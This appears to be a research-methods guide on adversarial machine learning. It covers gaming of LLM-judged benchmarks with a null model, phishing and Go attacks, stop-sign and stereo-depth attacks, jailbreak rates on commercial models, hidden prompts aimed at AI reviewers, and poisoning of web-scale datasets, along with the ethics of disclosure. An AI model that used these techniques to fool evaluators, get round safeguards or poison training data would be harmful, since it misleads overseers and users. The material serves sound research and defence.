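*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested these benchmarks with a **null model**, a program that ignores the question and always returns the same text. It achieved top-ranking results, winning 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length and scoring 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench.

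The benchmark's organisers added the length correction to counter gaming, because developers could raise their win rates by making answers longer. It did nothing about text chosen to influence the judge. The obvious next correction is to reject any model that gives the same answer to different questions, but the paper warns that a cheat could use a language model to write varied and less conspicuous answers. As with any automated judge, people checking a random sample would probably notice answers unrelated to the questions.

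The experiment shows that a model with no ability could score highly on these benchmarks, but not that any developer cheated this way. Organisers of a new benchmark could include null models from the start, as a medical trial includes a placebo, and check whether they score near the bottom.

### Choosing a method

A student who wants to study gaming can choose among methods that support quite different conclusions.

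| Method | Example | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Milli and colleagues on social burden | What follows if people respond as assumed | Whether they do |
| Simulation | Retraining against people who respond | That a rule can fail, and which assumptions matter | How often it fails in use |
| Field experiment | Phone data in Kenya | How people respond to a rule when they can earn money | Responses over years or to larger rewards |
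| Audit with paired inputs | AI reviewers | How one change affects a particular system | Whether people make that change |
| Analysis of records | Poverty scores in Colombia | That manipulation happened, and when | Who did it, and cheating that left no trace |

Theory and simulation are cheap and need no participants, but both can mislead if the student designs and tests a rule under the same assumptions. A rule designed for people who know it and respond perfectly will do well when tested on such people. She can guard against this by testing the rule under different assumptions, such as costs twice as high or people who misread the formula. Hardt and colleagues did something similar when they tested their classifier with inaccurate costs.

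For the project on disclosed scoring rules, the student needs a field experiment in which only half the participants learn the rule. If disclosure raises both the program's scores and the experts' independent grades, people have improved their work, but if it raises only the scores, they have gamed the rule. The Kenyan experiment couldn't be used to tell improvement from gaming, because sending fewer texts for a week doesn't make anyone a high earner.

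She also needs enough participants to tell the two outcomes apart. With 100 people in each group and expert grades that typically vary by 15 points out of 100, the 95% interval for the difference in grades is about 4 points either way. A rise of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from no improvement. Participants may also tell one another the rule, which would make the groups more alike and hide part of its effect. She could disclose the rule to whole classes instead of individuals, but she would need many more people, because students in the same class tend to do similar work.

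## Judging what laboratory results mean for deployed systems

Suppose a student prints stickers that make a road-sign classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit. A newspaper might conclude that self-driving cars are unsafe. That conclusion moves from "someone can fool this model in the laboratory" to "this product is unreliable", and it can go wrong in at least five ways:

- Outdoor conditions may spoil the attack, because the camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles, in sun or rain.
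- The model is one part of a larger system. Another part may correct its mistake or stop the altered input before the model receives it.
- A person may step in. A driver can brake, and an analyst can look at a suspicious web page.
- Perhaps nobody gains anything from the mistake.
- The attacker may have a cheaper way to get the same result, such as knocking the sign over.

For these reasons, an attack usually succeeds less often against a product than against a model in the laboratory. But a product can also be weaker than its model, because an attacker may be able to target something other than the model.

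### The case that attackers use simpler means

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses three case studies to argue that real attackers mostly ignore the methods that fill the research literature. Four of its six authors worked in industry, at Meta, Norton and the AI security firm Robust Intelligence.

The first describes how Facebook fights spam. Researchers usually assume that a single classifier reads a message and that the spammer sees its decision at once. A post on Facebook must pass four layers of checks. The first looks for scripts and bots, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as acting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of neural network that researchers attack. A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer stopped him, and the same post may get a different response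 next time.

Suppose each of the first three layers lets 20% of spam through and the content classifier misses 10%. Then 0.08% of spam gets past all four layers. An attack that makes the classifier miss 90% raises this to 0.72%. The laboratory figure of 90% is far above the spammer's success rate against the whole system, but the attack still gets nine times as much spam through. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but someone who posts by hand from a stolen account might get past several at once. Apruzzese and colleagues don't report how much spam each layer stops.

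In the second case study, researchers looked for adversarial examples in the records of a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to recognise logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 web pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred its logo on 23, cropped the logo on 20 and left out the name on 16. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and they can do so without computing a model's gradients.

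This sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. It would miss a well-made adversarial example, because the detector would have classified the page as harmless with high confidence and no analyst would have seen it. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't rule out the use of gradients, since a blurred logo could come from guesswork or from an algorithm, and usually only the criminal knows which.

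In the third case study, contestants in a 2021 competition altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. Their results show that the number of queries, the usual measure of an attack's efficiency, doesn't measure how much labour the attack takes. The winning team of two used 320 queries and finished on day 42, while the person who came third used 608 and finished on day 12. The 42 days exaggerate the winners' work, since they deliberately waited to see how the others did. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, but these were automated and probably took little human effort.

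### What the sceptics ask of researchers

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that the four main security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% covered only deep learning, 63% used images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% included experiments on a real system, and 27% didn't mention costs.

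They ask researchers for four things. The first is a threat model that covers every component of the system. Papers use "black-box" for attackers who know very different things, and often don't specify whether the box is the model or the whole product. The second is an estimate of what the attack costs the attacker and what the defence costs the defender, including people's time. The third is closer work with companies, because an outsider can't build a realistic copy of a system whose design is secret. The fourth is that researchers publish their code, which about half of the papers had done, and treat mistakes in other people's code as something to learn from, so that fear of ridicule doesn't stop anyone from sharing.

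The argument about the effort an attack requires is partly out of date. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who thought computing an adversarial example took little effort compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace. In 2022 people had to do most of the engineering for such a tool, but AI agents can now do a lot of it.

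### Incidents and surveys up to 2026

There is little systematic evidence about real incidents. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database, a public collection, held more than 1,600 reports. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched it, they got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Such attacks may be rare, but victims may also fail to notice them, and companies that do notice have little reason to publicise them.

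More recently, Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) described a study by Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, of prompts and coding sessions that hackers had accidentally left exposed online. According to IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Talos found no sophisticated techniques for getting round the models' safeguards, and the hackers usually just claimed to have permission. This supports the sceptics, but although the hackers varied in skill, those who leave their records exposed may be less careful than others, and perhaps less likely to use advanced methods.

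The researchers who hid instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts in 2025 also used a simple method, which required no computation or access to the reviewing model.

Surveys of practitioners show what worries them, which may not match the attacks they face. In a 2020 study, most participants from 28 companies didn't know what to say when asked about adversarial machine learning. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed professionals about the same subject in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Those with a cybersecurity background were more likely to be concerned about attacks, while a machine learning background made no clear difference.

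The survey had only 12 participants, recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni network. The link between security education and concern had a p-value of 0.017, but it was one of six comparisons. The usual correction for that many would lower the significance threshold to about 0.008, and neither security education nor security work experience would meet it. The results justify a larger survey, but they can't establish what the industry thinks.

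### Superhuman Go programs

The argument for worst-case testing is that good average performance can hide a weakness that a determined opponent will find. Research on Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones, provides an example.

KataGo, a free Go program, is much stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. They could query a copy of KataGo's network but didn't use its gradients. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by leading KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then gradually surrounding the ring, rather than by playing well. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late.

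The attack also beat other strong programs some of the time, so the weakness was not limited to KataGo. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

Pelrine's games weaken the conclusion that sceptics draw from simple attacks. He computed nothing at the board, but he knew what to do because a program had spent a long time searching for a weakness. Similarly, a trick that criminals carry out by hand may have come from someone else's published calculation.

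In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to repair the weakness. Some repairs stopped the known attacks, so the researchers trained new attackers against each repaired program.

| Repair | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made positions that contain the trap | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
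| A different kind of network, the vision transformer | 78% |

Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring trick. The repaired programs had learned to counter some versions of it but not to judge rings correctly in general.

Go helps the attacker because he can practise on a copy of the program for millions of games, he always knows whether he has won, and no other component checks the program's moves. A bank, by contrast, can hide its model, limit the number of attempts and have a person review large loans. Go also helps the defender, since the rules are fixed and the program can generate unlimited practice games. The studies therefore can't show that a particular product has a simple fatal weakness, but they do show that excellent average results are no evidence against one.

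### Stop signs, from the laboratory to the road

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed stickers that would still fool a classifier when the camera moved. They looked for the pattern $\delta$ that minimises

$$\lambda \|M \cdot \delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\left[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M \cdot \delta)), y^*\big)\right]$$

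The mask $M$ confines the pattern to chosen areas of the sign, and the first term keeps the change small. The second term, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is the classifier's average loss for the attacker's target label, $y^*$, over many photographs $x_i$ of the sign. $T_i$ distorts the pattern to match the angle and distance of each photograph. Averaging makes the search favour patterns that work from many positions.

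Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and an image classifier labeled it "speed limit 45" in 100% of the laboratory pictures and in 84.8% of the video frames they sampled from a moving car. They had trained the classifier themselves to distinguish 17 American signs and knew its weights; they did not test any car's own driving system. They filmed with a smartphone mounted on the car and cropped each frame to the sign by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the classifier labeled the sign "speed limit 45" about 70% of the time and gave a wrong label of any kind about 90% of the time.

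A car uses a **detector** to find a sign in the whole scene before it can read it. In July 2017, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) presented experiments in which altered road signs failed to fool detectors. By December, three of the same four researchers had fooled two standard detectors, including with physical objects, although they needed large changes (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) later reported that printed signs had consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

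### Thirty tests on four commercial cars

A test on one car provides little evidence about cars in general. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling brands. They tested Eykholt and colleagues' method, called RP2, and two later methods, SIB and FTE. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on public models and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They then drove towards each sign three times and checked whether the car displayed it to the driver.

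| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Each combination consists of a car, a type of sign, a method and a public model. The attack succeeded in all three runs for each of the two combinations that worked. Both involved stop signs and the same car, which still recognised speed limit signs. The method with the best published results had no effect on any of the four cars.

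Wang and colleagues think part of the explanation is that cars store the signs they detect. Three of the four cars stored a sign after detecting it for only one second. They still had it in memory a minute later, and kept it until they had driven past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten independent moments and the attack succeeds 90% of the time at each, it hides the sign on only 35% of approaches. Making a false sign appear is easier, because one success is enough. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time at each moment would make a false sign appear on 65% of approaches.

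But memory can't explain all the failed attacks. Every attack failed on the one car that didn't store signs in memory, while the car on which two attacks worked did store them. The stickers probably also transferred poorly to the cars' models.

The tests have limits too. The researchers drove at 5 miles an hour on a sunny rooftop car park, and they recorded what the car displayed rather than whether it would have stopped. They also had to rebuild all three methods because the original code wasn't public. Three failures in a row prove little about a single combination, because an attack that works 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. But since 28 combinations never worked, it is safe to conclude that these attacks don't work on cars in general.

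UC Irvine (2025), where most of the researchers worked, presented the study as evidence that cheap attacks can make traffic signs undetectable to some vehicles. That is true of one of the four cars. Readers need the other 28 results to judge cars in general.

A car can also make a dangerous decision when its model works as intended. Apruzzese and colleagues describe experiments by Ben Nassi and colleagues in which real cars stopped for projected human figures. The cars' designers had given priority to human shapes, so attackers could stop the cars just by projecting one.

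### Stripes that mislead depth estimation

In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) announced an attack on a different part of a vehicle's vision. Many robots and some cars estimate distance with two cameras side by side. The software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted from one to the other. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart, the focal length in pixels is $f$ and the shift is $d$ pixels, then the distance to the point is

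$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

With $f$ = 1,000 and $B$ = 0.3 metres, a car 30 metres away has a shift of 10 pixels. If the back of the car has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match the wrong pair, because each stripe looks like its neighbours. A shift of 15 pixels would put the car at 20 metres, and a shift of 5 would put it at 60.

The Florida researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. They found the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models, and even a small pattern could cause the error. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, pointed out that fences and other regular objects can cause it without any attacker. The finding therefore matters for safety even if the sceptics are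 right about attackers' motives.

The announcement gives no success rates and doesn't report that a complete car braked in traffic. The researchers used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site, but the announcement doesn't specify whether the vehicle tests included the attack, their defences, or both. A car with radar or lidar, which measure distance directly, might reject the false reading.

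Other studies disagree about how easy the attack is. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeating a pattern within a patch did almost nothing: a patch 7 metres away appeared to be at 7.1 metres. The researchers had to optimise the patch's structure to get an effect. The Florida team may have used a larger pattern or more vulnerable software. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) used a computed camouflage texture to blend an object into the background. With this texture, a full set of driving software missed obstacles and planned faulty paths.

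The full Florida paper, due at ACM CCS in November 2026, may settle some of these questions. A direct test would be to drive a complete car with all its usual sensors towards the pattern, plain projected light and an ordinary vehicle, many times each, and record when it brakes.

### What a 1% success rate means after many tries

An attack that works 1% of the time may sound harmless, but an attacker can often try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

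$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 0.01 and $n$ = 100, this probability is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. It passes 50% at 69 tries and 95% at 299.

The formula is often wrong for real systems because the tries aren't independent. In the table, the average success rate of a first try is always 1%, but the results after 100 tries differ greatly.

| Situation | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries |
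|---|---|
| Independent tries at the same rate | 63% |
| Half the targets fail 2% of the time, the others never | 43% |
| One target in 100 always fails, the others never | 1% |
| Independent tries, but each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account closed | 17% |

The tests on cars were close to the third case. Across the 30 combinations, the attacks succeeded 6.67% of the time, but each combination either always worked or never did. If an attacker's stickers had failed three times on one car, driving it past the same sign a hundred times would probably not have helped. Trying another car or another sticker would have given him a better chance.

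Later tries can also be more likely to succeed than earlier ones, because the attacker learns from his failures. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026) describes tests of 15 commercial language models. Attacks with a single message succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the range was 7.9% to 88.3%, and the models ranked in a different order. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results. The change in order still matters when comparing models, because the one that best resists a single message may not best resist a persistent attacker.

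Whether many tries are worthwhile depends on what they cost and how much a success earns. If each try uses up a $2 account, an attack with a 1% success rate costs $200 per success on average. That will deter a spammer who earns $5 from each delivered message, but not a thief who can empty a bank account.

### How findings reach standards and law

Companies often learn of research findings through public catalogues. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* gives companies a common vocabulary, but using it is voluntary, and it sets no minimum level of robustness for products.

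MITRE ATLAS is more practical. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled it on its widely used catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. ATLAS lists the steps an attacker might take against an AI system, from gathering information to causing harm, and links them to case studies. A security team can go through the list and ask which steps would work against its own product.

The case studies in ATLAS include both real crimes and researchers' exercises, so a technique's inclusion is not evidence that criminals use it often. In one real case, two people in China got past a tax office's face recognition by feeding it prepared video in place of the phone camera's picture, and collected $77 million with fake invoices. A more robust recognition model might not have stopped them, because the video showed a matching face.

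Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against attacks that some of this research studies, including poisoning, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The Act classes most systems that screen job applicants or score people's credit as high-risk, but not ordinary spam filters.

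These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, but the EU has to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for approving vehicles.

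Article 15 sets no minimum robust accuracy or maximum attack success rate. It leaves the details to technical standards, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The choice of test therefore matters, because a standard that only required accuracy under small pixel changes would not address hidden text in a CV. The article's wording seems to cover hidden text, as an input designed to make the model err. It is less clear whether it covers the borrower who spreads his debt over three cards, since all his figures are true.

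## Testing live systems, ethics and disclosure

A student who wants to know whether hidden text improves a CV's ranking could send doctored CVs to real employers. But a doctored CV that reaches a shortlist might take an interview slot from a real applicant, and the screening company might treat the test as an attack. Before she starts, she has to decide whether she needs a live system, find out what its provider permits, and work out whom the test could harm.

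### Whether a copy or an open model will do

A model she runs on her own computer is nearly always the safer choice. Nobody else depends on it, no provider can close her account, and it stays the same throughout the study. It also makes failures easier to explain. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that an outsider who gets no answer from a commercial service often can't tell whether a filter caught the request, the model refused, or the interface cut off the reply.

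The researcher needs to test the live system only if her claim is about that system, such as a particular CV-screening service. Even then, she may be able to open an employer's account and use it to rank invented CVs for an invented vacancy, so no real applicant competes with them.

### What providers permit

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared the terms of service of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. The restrictions differed substantially in how strict and specific they were, and created particular difficulties for security research. OpenAI, for example, forbids users to bypass its safety measures, which covers most attacks. It also forbids them to extract output automatically, which, read literally, covers any script that collects answers. Business and programming accounts may have different terms, so the student has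 to read those for the account she will use.

Companies invite some kinds of testing. In March 2026, OpenAI began paying for reports of prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). An attack that works 10% of the time doesn't qualify, although it could still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. The programme excludes jailbreaks, except in private campaigns that researchers apply to join.

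Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes adversarial testing of the company's models, and its bug bounty rules of May 2026 exclude jailbreaks and harmful content. Anthropic still asks people to report jailbreaks by email. A separate Anthropic programme offers accepted participants up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful questions. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 in a similar programme on biological risks. These programmes give the clearest permission to test, but the companies choose the participants and the subject. Before joining, a student should check whether she may publish her findings.

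### Legal risks

The most likely penalty for breaking a provider's terms is losing the account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Such suspensions can cost hundreds of dollars in lost fees. The cases come from researchers' experience and informal discussions, so they don't show how common suspensions are. Even a small risk of suspension matters to a student who needs the same account for the rest of her thesis.

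A company could also sue. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows claims against people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how these laws apply to someone who types unusual prompts into her own account. But when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

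Some violations of both laws are crimes. Since 2022, US Department of Justice policy has been that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work that looks for security flaws, avoids harm and mainly serves to improve security. The policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and a study of biased or offensive answers may not count as security research.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime, and EU countries have similar offences. The student should get advice from her university's legal office before she sends the first query. In some places, generating certain content is illegal even for research and even with the company's permission.

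### Safe harbours

A **safe harbour** is a promise not to penalise people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for two such promises. The first is not to sue researchers who act in good faith, report flaws promptly and avoid harming users. The second is to try not to suspend these researchers' accounts, and to restore any suspended by mistake.

Criminals might claim to be researchers. This is a minor problem for the promise not to sue, because anyone who broke the rules would lose its protection when a court examined their conduct. It is a bigger problem for protecting researchers' accounts, because the company has to tell researchers from criminals during the testing. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and non-profit organisations could vouch for researchers and take responsibility for misuse. They acknowledge that this would achieve little if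 companies accepted only a few organisations or shut out their critics.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other organisations, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. An organisation that adopts it promises to treat good-faith research as authorised, not to sue, to waive some of its terms, and to support researchers if someone else sues them. The safe harbour covers only systems the organisation owns or controls. A CV-screening company could therefore promise not to sue the student, but it could not stop the maker of a language model it rents from suing.

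Each organisation has to opt in, and opting in doesn't add any systems to the list that researchers may test. HackerOne's guidance also recommends that an organisation should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith. Anthropic runs its bug bounty through HackerOne but reserves "final and sole discretion" over this question. A student who emails Anthropic a jailbreak can't be certain that its safe harbour covers the testing that produced it.

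### Ethics review

Permission from the provider doesn't protect anyone else. A **stakeholder analysis** lists the people whom a study or its publication could affect, and what each could gain or lose. For the CV study, these include applicants, recruiters, the screening company, and job seekers who lose out if others copy the trick after publication. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that authors may neglect ethical problems because they don't know what their work could lead to. Researchers who write the analysis before running their experiments can still change the experiments in response.

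University ethics boards mainly review research that involves human participants or personal data, such as the Kenyan phone experiment. A test with invented CVs may not need full review, but the board should decide. ACM CCS told authors in 2026 that ethics board approval was neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient, and that it expected them to reason about the ethics themselves.

For its 2026 security conference, USENIX required an ethics appendix with a stakeholder analysis or a justification for using another approach. For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages the appendix but no longer requires it. Reviewers will still assess the ethics of both the research and its implications, and they can reject a paper on ethical grounds or ask for more information. USENIX still requires an appendix on the availability of code and data.

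NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, has authors fill in a checklist. In 2025 they had to state whether they had followed the conference's code of ethics, what harm their work might cause, how they would limit misuse of any risky models or data they released, and whether research with human participants had the necessary approval. They could answer "no" and give a reason, but the conference rejected papers that left out the checklist.

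### Testing whether web-scale datasets could be poisoned

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied a live system without harming it. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and users have to download the images themselves. If a domain on the list has expired, anyone can buy it and supply different images. The researchers calculated that controlling 0.01% of one such dataset, LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost at most $60 a year.

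They also studied Wikipedia, which publishes regular snapshots that many developers use as training data. An attacker who edits an article just before the snapshot could get false text into it, even if an editor removes the text from the live page minutes later.

| Question | What the researchers did | What they avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Can a stranger control part of a dataset? | Bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets | Supplying any images |
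| Do people still download these datasets? | Counted requests to those domains | Storing visitors' IP addresses in plain form |
| Would planted images change a model? | Replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it | Putting altered images online |
| Could false text get into a Wikipedia snapshot? | Studied 18 months of past edits and how quickly editors reversed them | Editing Wikipedia |

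The purchased domains returned the usual "not found" error, so people downloading a dataset noticed no difference. A notice on each domain explained the study and offered to return the domain to its previous owner, but nobody asked for one back. Carlini and colleagues reported more than 800 downloads over six months that an attacker could have poisoned, although their paper describes twelve months of logging. In their private experiment, the planted images made the model misclassify the chosen picture 60% of the time. Together, these results show that the attack was practical, although nobody outside the team received a poisoned image.

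Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, but this figure doesn't account for bans and limits on rapid editing. Test edits would have given a more precise measurement, but the researchers decided that making them would be unethical.

The institution's ethics board classed the research as exempt, although it involved recording people's activity without their knowledge. The researchers stored each IP address as a hash, a code calculated from the address. A student who copies this design should add a secret value to each address before hashing it, because there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and a computer can try them all.

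The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six datasets now include a hash of each image, which reveals any change to the file. They also added a check to the program that sent about three quarters of the requests they received. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged its weakness before the paper came out.

The hash check that fixes this also rejects harmless changes such as resizing. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Existing maintainers had been told about the problem, but new maintainers released three datasets without hashes after the paper first appeared.

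### Whom to tell and how long to wait

In **coordinated disclosure**, a researcher privately reports a flaw to the people responsible for the system and agrees with them on when to publish it. If hidden text fools a screening service, the student should tell the service, and also the maker of the underlying model if the same text works on it. Anthropic asks researchers to report separately to each affected AI company. If many products share one component, its maintainer may be able to protect most users at once, as in the dataset case.

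Longpre and colleagues give 90 days as the usual wait between reporting a flaw and publishing it. Anthropic asks researchers not to publish until it gives written permission, and its policy sets no maximum delay. The student should therefore propose a publication date in her first message. If she reports the flaw on 26 January 2027, the next USENIX Security deadline, the 90 days end on 26 April, before the conference publishes that round's papers on 11 August. The conference also allows authors to contact companies during review.

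OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. It allows publication before a fix if the vendor is unlikely to act or hasn't acted with proper diligence. A student can reasonably apply the same standard to an AI company that ignores her, after checking her legal position.

Some flaws affect a whole class of models and have no known fix. A student who waits for a patch may never publish, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A fixed delay before publication is still useful, because companies can use it to add monitoring or restrict what their agents may do. After the delay, the student can report the kind of weakness, the affected models, the success rates and any partial protection, and leave out inputs that still work against products in use.

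### Publishing attack code and examples

Other researchers need attack code to check results and test new defences. Without it, they have to rebuild the attack, as researchers did when they tested stickers on four commercial cars. Secrecy can also favour insiders. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers who are unsure what they may publish sometimes share findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce and delays public warnings.

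The argument against publishing the code is that a working tool saves attackers time and lets some people run attacks they could never have built from a paper. This argument is weaker if the method is simple enough to rebuild from the description, and AI agents now make rebuilding easier. Withholding the code may still give a company time to respond.

Releasing code is easiest to justify when it attacks a research model and helps people test defences, and hardest when it contains inputs that work immediately against a product with no protection. When a study contains both, as many do, the student can publish the code for the open model, the scoring program and the overall results, but withhold the exact text that fools the live service.

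USENIX normally requires authors to release their code and data, but they can withhold material that would help attackers if they explain why. They should still give that material to the reviewers if possible, so that someone outside the team can check the result.

### A decision record

According to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*, authors for the 2026 conference had to attest that they had considered the ethics of their research and that their plans after publication were ethical. A dated record makes such a statement easier to check. The record should begin before the first live test, but a student may have to start one halfway through a project. Carlini, for example, writes that he was not looking for a practical poisoning attack when he noticed that he could buy domains listed in a dataset.

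The entries below are for an imaginary test of the CV-screening service.

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | This service ranks a CV higher when it contains hidden text |
| Need for a live test | An open model shows the same effect, but can't establish whether the service has it |
| Permission | Written consent from the service on 2 November 2026; saved copies of its terms and the model maker's terms |
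| Legal advice | Name of the adviser, date, and any conditions |
| People at risk | No real applicants or recruiters during the test; honest job seekers if others copy the method |
| Ethics board | Reference number and decision, or the board's reason for not reviewing the study |
| Limits | Invented CVs and an invented vacancy; at most 500 submissions; stop if anyone else's data appears |
| Disclosure | Reports to the service and the model maker on 26 January 2027; no publication before 26 April |
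| Release | Public code for the open model and the scoring; working text for the live service to reviewers only |
| Outcome | Replies, fixes, results of a retest, and any change to this plan with the reason |

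## Writing and examining the thesis

By her fourth year, the student may have three or four papers that different reviewers accepted for different reasons. The thesis needs a conclusion that no single paper could support, and the examiners will ask whether the papers together support it. Several theses from 2025 and 2026 show how a candidate can connect separate projects and where the connections are weak.

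### One claim from four projects

Andre Kassis (2026) wrote his thesis, *Assumption Stress-Testing for Machine Learning Security*, at the University of Waterloo in Canada. He argues that critical security failures come from flawed or poorly examined assumptions, not from weaknesses of individual models. He finds an assumption on which a whole class of security mechanisms depends and then designs a worst-case test of it. Three of his four projects are attacks.

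| Project | Assumption tested | What the attacker has | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice authentication | Software can tell machine-made speech from a human voice | "Accept" or "reject" only, and six attempts | Success rates of up to 99% |
| Image watermarks | People who can't build an image generator can't remove its watermark | No access to the detector or details of the scheme | Best detection rate for the sturdiest type fell to 43% |
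| Purification of attacked images | A cleaned image resembles a natural one | Full knowledge of the defence | Accuracy fell below 20%, and close to zero under a different limit on changes |

A bank that identifies callers by voice may check three things: whether the voice matches the customer's, whether a machine produced it, and whether the caller spoke the requested phrase. In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Kassis and Hengartner tested attacks on all three checks together, using 14 detectors of machine-made speech, five speaker verification systems and two transcription services. The highest success rate against any combination was 99%, counting an attack as successful if one of up to six attempts got through. They concluded that the detectors had learned cues that are easy to identify and forge.

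The watermark project concerns hidden signals that companies put in generated pictures so that a detector can recognise them. Kassis and Hengartner tested seven such schemes in *UnMarker* (2025).

The third project is about **purification**, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a model trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. The noise is supposed to hide the attacker's change. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, in *DiffBreak* (2025), proved that an attacker who follows the exact gradient through the whole purification process steers the diffusion model itself, so the cleaned image may not be a natural one.

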